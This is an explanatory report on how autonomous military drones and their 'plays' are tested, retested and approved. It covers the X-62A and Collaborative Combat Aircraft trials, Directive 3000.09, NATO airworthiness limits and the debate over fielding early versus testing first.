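The agents did not have to find their opponent. According to Search, they received the other aircraft's data directly, probably fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits every second. The X-62A also did not face jamming, an uncooperative adversary or any mission other than air combat. In an operation, a radar warning receiver may report threats that aren't there, and an aircraft without satellite navigation may drift 0.8 nautical miles or more in an hour. An agent that fights well with perfect information may fight badly with that kind of data. AVweb's *DARPA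 Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won, so nobody outside the program can tell how well these agents fought.

### Trials of Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Most public information about their trials in 2026 concerns demonstrations, which show that a system can do something at least once in conditions its owners chose. In an evaluation, testers set the conditions and pass criteria in advance and count the failures, and the system can fail.

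In February, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, to change waypoints, fly patrols and engage simulated threats. General Atomics announced the flight but gave few details, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, first flew on a YFQ-44A the same month. The company's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the software completed every test point. This flight was closer to an evaluation than the MQ-20 flight, since somebody must have set the test points beforehand, but they checked whether the software worked with the aircraft rather than how well it performed in combat.

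Crewed fighters flew beside CCAs during the summer without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one YFQ-44A, which carried them out as maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, according to the Air Force's account in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force called this a demonstration. *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026) lists a test and evaluation squadron among the participants, so the Air Force may well have scored the flight privately. The public accounts do not give the number of directives or how many the aircraft carried out correctly.

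*Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) relays Shield AI's account that Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft used tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Flying several aircraft together is harder than directing one, because each aircraft's adaptation changes the situation for the others. One successful flight cannot show how often the formation would break down.

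The Air Force prepared for weapons tests in stages. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the YFQ-44A first carried inert weapons to check its handling. Testers then checked in simulation that operators' commands reached the weapon correctly. In July, the YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a digital target, and the YFQ-42A did the same in November (DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026)). Firing at a digital target tests the launch and the chain of commands before it, but not whether the aircraft can detect and track a real opponent trying to escape.

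The Experimental Operations Unit, which prepares CCAs for service, also flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the flights as operator-led experimentation to inform tactics and procedures. Such flights help crews decide which plays they need. But the flights are not repeated trials of one behavior, because operators change what they do as they learn.

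Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that two CCAs of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida for Exercise Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for either type. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit had said in September that the CCA part would be small. Bartlett hoped to learn whether pilots come to trust the aircraft and whether basics such as the radio and the button for designating a target work.

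An exercise can expose plays to situations that their designers did not script, such as the pilot of a crewed aircraft changing the plan halfway through. It is a poor way to measure a failure rate, since even 30 flights without a failure would be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would release only limited details afterward. Without the criteria, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the aircraft passed an evaluation or gave another demonstration.

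### Staged licensing or fixed certification

Under fixed certification, a developer shows that one version of a system meets a set of criteria, and must show this again after a significant change. Some engineers propose licensing adaptive systems in stages instead, as aviation authorities license pilots. A student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, then with passengers, and needs a further qualification to fly in cloud. Similarly, an uncrewed aircraft might first be licensed to run a search play over an empty range, then over soldiers in training, and later near a town.

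Supporters point out that no test program can cover every situation an adaptive play might meet, while supervised use produces far more evidence. If a commander wants less than a 0.01 percent chance per flight that a drone strays from its area, the commander needs 30,000 flights without straying under the 3/n rule. A hundred drones flying twice a day would complete them in 150 days. Under fixed certification, the drones could not fly until someone found another way to get that evidence.

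Critics doubt that evidence from one stage of testing applies to the next. Thirty thousand flights over an empty range involve no civilian helicopters, so they provide little evidence of how the play would respond to one. An examiner can license a human pilot after a short flight because people are similar enough that someone who handles a crosswind calmly probably has good judgment in other respects, but a neural network that handles the crosswind equally well may not.

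DARPA chose dogfighting as its starting point partly because human pilots must master basic maneuvers before they learn harder missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Pilots build on those maneuvers in later training, but a network trained only to dogfight has learned nothing about escorting a convoy. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot told Kohler that every lesson from the X-62A applies to any task for an autonomous system. This claim is more plausible for what the testers learned than for what the agents did.

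Unlike human pilots, who make different mistakes, drones running the same software share the same faults, so an enemy who finds one fault can use it against the whole fleet. But every drone's flights also count toward the fleet's record, as long as the software stays the same. If engineers update it every month, a hundred drones complete at most about 6,000 flights with each version, which supports a bound of only 0.05 percent.

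Test programs already expand a vehicle's permissions in stages. The US Navy and Shield AI first validated control laws and basic autonomous behaviors on a BQM-177A target drone, then flew it on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range (NAVAIR (2026)). The dispute is over whether permissions should keep expanding after vehicles enter service. The CCA program could allow this, since the Air Force ordered production aircraft in June 2026, six months before their first large exercise.

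Staged licensing makes most sense when the next stage increases a hazard that the play has already encountered, such as wind rising from 8 to 10 metres a second. It makes least sense for a new kind of hazard, such as jamming or civilian traffic, which needs its own tests first. Fixed certification suits the parts that rarely change and that everything else depends on, such as the safety monitor and the backup controller.

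### Retesting after an update

Daily software updates were acceptable on the X-62A because it carried safety pilots, but a CCA has no pilot on board. Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for CCA mission software, which the Air Force can upgrade separately from the aircraft. Monthly upgrades on both aircraft types would create 24 new combinations of software and aircraft a year. Retesting each with 27 live flights, as in the search plan, would take 648 flights. Most retesting therefore has to be done in simulation, regardless of what the law requires.

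When engineers change a behavior tree, they can trace which tests the change affects. If they rewrite the branch that handles a lost drone, they repeat the tests that reach that branch and the tests of every play that may follow it. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, so engineers cannot assume that any earlier test result still holds.

Running the old and new versions through the same scenarios, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and its predecessor, shows more than comparing their averages does. Suppose the old version fails 243 of the 24,300 simulated searches and the new one fails 200. The new version fails less often overall, but it may have fixed 103 failures and introduced 60 new ones. If most of the 60 involve drones near a village, a commander there is better off with the old version.

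Developers naturally train the next version on the scenarios that the last one failed. After several rounds, the network may have learned those scenarios without getting better at searching. Testers can guard against this with a second set of scenarios that the developers never see, and they need to replace any that leak.

### Monitoring after fielding

Once crews use a play, testers can compare its results with the tested success rate. If a search should succeed 90 percent of the time, a crew that runs ten searches a week will see six or fewer successes in only about 1.3 percent of weeks, so such a result is worth investigating. With 50 crews, though, chance alone will produce about two such results every three weeks. Pooling the crews' results makes smaller changes detectable, such as a fall from 90 to 85 percent over 500 searches, but a pooled figure can hide a fault that occurs only in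 woods.

Two other records can give earlier warning: how often the safety monitor overrides the play, which may increase before any drone crashes, and how often crews call the play outside its operating domain. An enemy who learns to hide from the drones can also lower the success rate without any change to the software.

Combat records tend to leave out failures. If a drone is shot down, its log is lost with it, and a jammed drone cannot send its log by radio. Testers who study only the logs they receive will overestimate how well the play works, so they have to count every launch and treat a missing log as a possible failure.

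### Plays that software assembles during a mission

A planner or a language model can combine approved plays into a new one during a mission. An operator might say "watch the bridge until the convoy has crossed, then follow it", and the software would build a behavior tree that nobody has tested. Testers can examine the software that assembles such plays and check each new one before it runs.

Testers give the assembler many orders and inspect the results. A language model may respond differently to different wordings, or to the same wording on another day. Two hundred orders in ten wordings each, with five repeats, produce 10,000 results, too many for people to read. A program can check that each result contains only approved plays and permitted parameter values, and that every play ends in a state that meets the next one's entry conditions. It can also compare the ten wordings of an order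 and flag those that led to different plays.

The same program can check each new play in the field, and a few quick simulations can then test it with the current wind and battery levels. If the play fails either step, the operator falls back on the approved playbook. These checks do not depend on how the software produced the play, so a new version of the language model does not require a new checker.

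A play can pass every check and still not be what the operator wanted. In the bridge example, the model might end the watch when the first truck has crossed instead of the last. Only the operator can catch this, so the control station should describe the play before it starts. It should generate the description from the finished tree with fixed phrases, such as "stop watching when one truck has crossed". A description written by the language model could repeat the operator's own words and hide the mistake.

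## What must be shown before a military behavior is fielded?

In the United States, the central rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that sets requirements for testing. It also requires three senior officials to approve some weapons before a unit can use them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023.

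The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, a commentary from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as unfinished. No replacement is publicly known as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is very probably still in force. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the current rules may be secret.

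### What the directive asks of testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults, and operational tests show whether the system works in realistic conditions. Together they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. A search play for armed drones would not meet this standard if testers had tried it only on parked trucks.

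The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the engagement or get the operator's input before continuing. A runtime monitor could enforce the time and area limits, but a drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach its operator, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will stop the engagement.

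The directive gives no acceptable failure rate, but it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. By the 3/n rule, the acceptable rate determines how many clean runs testers need, so most of the cost of testing depends on this unspecified rate. Under the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that never engages any target does not qualify.

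Some requirements concern whether operators can foresee what the system will do. The interface must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers therefore need to put ordinary trained operators at the controls.

#### Retesting after a change

After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system must go through further checks to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes changes in terms of operating states, which reflect the status of the system, and a state transition matrix, which records how the system can pass from one state to another. Applied to a small playbook, the matrix might look like this:

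| From | To search | To escort | To return home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | allowed | allowed |
| Escort | allowed | – | allowed |
| Return home | not allowed | not allowed | – |

Adding a fourth play to a playbook creates a new operating state, which needs its own tailored tests. It also creates up to six new transitions between plays, and a change to the transition matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Adding one play to a playbook of 20 creates up to 40 new transitions.

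This is the closest the directive comes to a rule about chained plays, and its usefulness depends on how finely engineers define a state. Suppose a revised search play ends with 25 percent battery instead of 45, so that escort may start with too little charge. The matrix shows this change if battery level is part of the state, but not if "search" is a single entry. A matrix for single drones also omits plays that run at the same time, because it has no entry for "search and escort together". The directive does require an analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior, which could cover such combinations, but it does not specify how many of them testers must examine.

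### Which plays fall under it

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Unarmed platforms are outside the directive altogether. Applied to some possible plays, the rules give these results:

| Play | Does the directive apply? | Must senior officials approve it? |
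|---|---|---|
| Unarmed camera drones search a valley | No | No |
| An armed drone follows one truck that the operator has selected, then fires | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed drones attack any radar of a given type in a valley | Yes, as autonomous | Yes |
| Drones shoot down a wave of missiles over a staffed base while an operator supervises | Yes, as autonomous | No |
| Drones choose enemy radars and jam them | Yes, as autonomous | No |

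The three camera drones that escorted the convoy and their lost-link routine would therefore need no approval under this directive. But the same routine on an armed drone would be part of a weapon system and have to meet the testing requirements.

A parameter value can move a play from one row to another. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator can enter either one into an "attack" play, that play alone gives the weapon an autonomous mode as well as a semi-autonomous one, and a weapon with both needs senior approval unless one of the exemptions applies.

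For weapons that need it, senior officials conduct one review before formal development and another before fielding. Before fielding, they have to confirm, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions
- operators have the training and the interface they need to exercise judgment over the use of force
- someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures
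- engineers have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended
- lawyers have reviewed it

Requiring a demonstration of quick reprogramming is sensible because some faults may appear only after fielding. But every correction is also a change, so the retesting rules apply to it.

Officials approve weapon systems, not individual behaviors. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The directive has no shorter process for a behavior already proven on another vehicle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

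Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the reviews have made. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

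The ordered update has also reopened the question of what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include software that selects targets and directs other systems to strike them. A program that assigned targets to armed drones across a whole playbook would then need its own approval. This would close a gap, since such a program can cause a wrong strike even if every drone follows its instructions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors a more limited update.

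### The Pentagon's test guidance

Two Department of Defense documents that took effect on 9 December 2024 govern operational testing more broadly. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general procedures, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies them to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual's title does not limit it to weapons, so an unarmed search play can fall outside Directive 3000.09 and still face an operational test.

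The Pentagon publishes guidebooks that recommend practices for developmental testing. In February 2025 it issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025). A guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September (Department of Defense, 2025) and lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies testers must follow. While that guidebook was in preparation, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, explained that removing human operators requires repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. A single test before fielding would therefore not be enough.

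The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that testing methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

The June memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and it called for an AI test range if money is available. It also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. That goes beyond a guarantee, which applies only while its assumptions hold. Testers can't cover everything outside a play's operating domain, but they can check how performance declines near the edge. If crews may call a search in winds of up to 8 metres a second, trials at 9 and 10 would show whether the drones gradually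 miss more trucks or suddenly start to collide.

### Who does the testing

Directive 3000.09 gives a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programs it judges. The office oversees standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for the largest programs, and evaluates whether weapons have met the standards. It also decides how much retesting each new operating state receives.

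In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. The services' own test agencies run most operational trials, so the cut alone does not show that drones are now tested less well. It will most likely affect oversight. If developers update their plays every month, about half as many people will have to decide which updates need new trials.

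The Pentagon has moved responsibility for buying drones. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

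*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission statement, which covers building and sustaining unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. The milestones in the article concern career fields, legal authorities and the choice of a commander. Neither the mission statement nor the milestones mention testing. The command could still help testers, since crews who work closely with engineers can report surprising behavior within days. But a single organization that buys, uses and judges the drones has a reason to be lenient, so an independent tester becomes more important.

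Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that Pentagon rules in effect since 8 September treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must pass the same reviews and security tests as code that people write. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must record which models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. Before deployment, they must also check that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks.

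If an AI tool rewrote a lost-link routine, a person would therefore have to approve the result. The reviewer would catch some errors but could easily miss a rare coincidence like the one that apparently caused the Fire Scout's routine to fail.

The same rules encourage the whole department to reuse software. Reusing library behaviors is attractive but slightly dangerous. Suppose engineers take a "stop at the boundary" play from a small ground robot, which needs 5 metres to stop, and put it on a faster vehicle that needs 50. The code is identical and passes the same review, but the guarantee now holds only if the vehicle has ten times the distance to stop. Engineers can reuse the code and much of the analysis, but they have to check the assumptions again on the new vehicle.

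### British and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 AI policy, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not the system carries a weapon. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. A neural network that finds trucks for an unarmed drone would fall under JSP 936 but not the American Directive 3000.09. The directive does apply to an armed drone that chooses its targets by simple hand-written rules, even if those rules aren't considered AI.

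Military airworthiness rules ask whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and some of them do give numbers. For fixed-wing drones between 15 and 150 kilograms, the NATO standard STANAG 4703 limits the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as an uncontrolled crash that could kill someone:

```
allowed probability per flight hour = 0.0015 / (maximum takeoff weight in kg)
```

A 60-kilogram drone is allowed at most one such failure per 40,000 flight hours. Showing this by flight testing alone would take 120,000 hours without a failure, so its makers must rely partly on analysis of the design. A numerical limit lets testers determine when the evidence is insufficient, which a requirement for "sufficient confidence" does not. But an aircraft can meet the limit and still search the wrong valley or attack the wrong truck, so airworthiness is only part of what must be shown before a play is fielded.

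Clearance to fly does not guarantee that a behavior is free of faults. British authorities cleared Watchkeeper for service in 2014, but one crashed that October after its computer registered a touchdown too early.

### Field early or test first?

Supporters of speed argue that a slow process also harms soldiers, who fight without equipment that could have protected them. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Hegseth said at Quantico that the lesson from Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November the Pentagon applied the same thinking to weapons that shoot down drones, with a memo on their lengthy approval process.

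CSIS makes the most developed case for fielding early. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. Its example of success is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which began in 2016 as a volunteer-made digital map and grew as frontline units asked for more. Delta is good evidence that early use produces software people want, but weaker evidence about autonomous behavior, since it mainly informs and coordinates people. CSIS is also inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is, describing it as already fielding fully autonomous systems but stating elsewhere that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a vehicle.

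US Senator Gallego (2026) made the case for testing first in a letter to Hegseth a week after the White House ordered the update. Gallego fears that a hasty revision will lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trigger such an incident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. This matters particularly for plays, because a clean record in ordinary use is little evidence of how a play will perform against an opponent looking for an input that makes it fail. The letter cites no incident of this kind, so it supports a warning but not an estimate of the risk.

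Wartime use produces far more flights than any test program. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. If 200,000 drones were divided equally among those types and each drone flew once, each type would make 500 flights a month. That would give a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 167 flights, but only about a 5 percent chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. Early fielding is therefore a good way to find common faults. Rare faults require a deliberate search, and an independent tester has less reason than the developer to stop searching.

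Evidence on outcomes does not settle the dispute. The X-62A team changed its software almost daily without an accident, but safety pilots were on board. The drone boats that collided and capsized a towboat belonged to a fast-moving program, while Watchkeeper crashed repeatedly under a more traditional one. These programs differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and the Pentagon does not publish the review records that might allow a better one.

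The two sides are closer than they seem. CSIS wants the experiments to take place in training and exercises, with systematic evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails. Directive 3000.09 does not count tests, exercises or experiments as fielding, so they do not need the approval it requires before fielding. The White House memorandum requires "rigorous" testing as well as speed. The two sides still disagree about how much independent evidence a weapon needs before its first real operation.

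Early use of an unarmed search play over empty country is reasonable if crews keep full records, because most failures would lose only time and a few drones. But before crews field a play that selects its own targets, independent testers should have tried to cause serious failures, because the first one in the field may kill the wrong people. Congress may eventually set some of these requirements. A Senate committee has already approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
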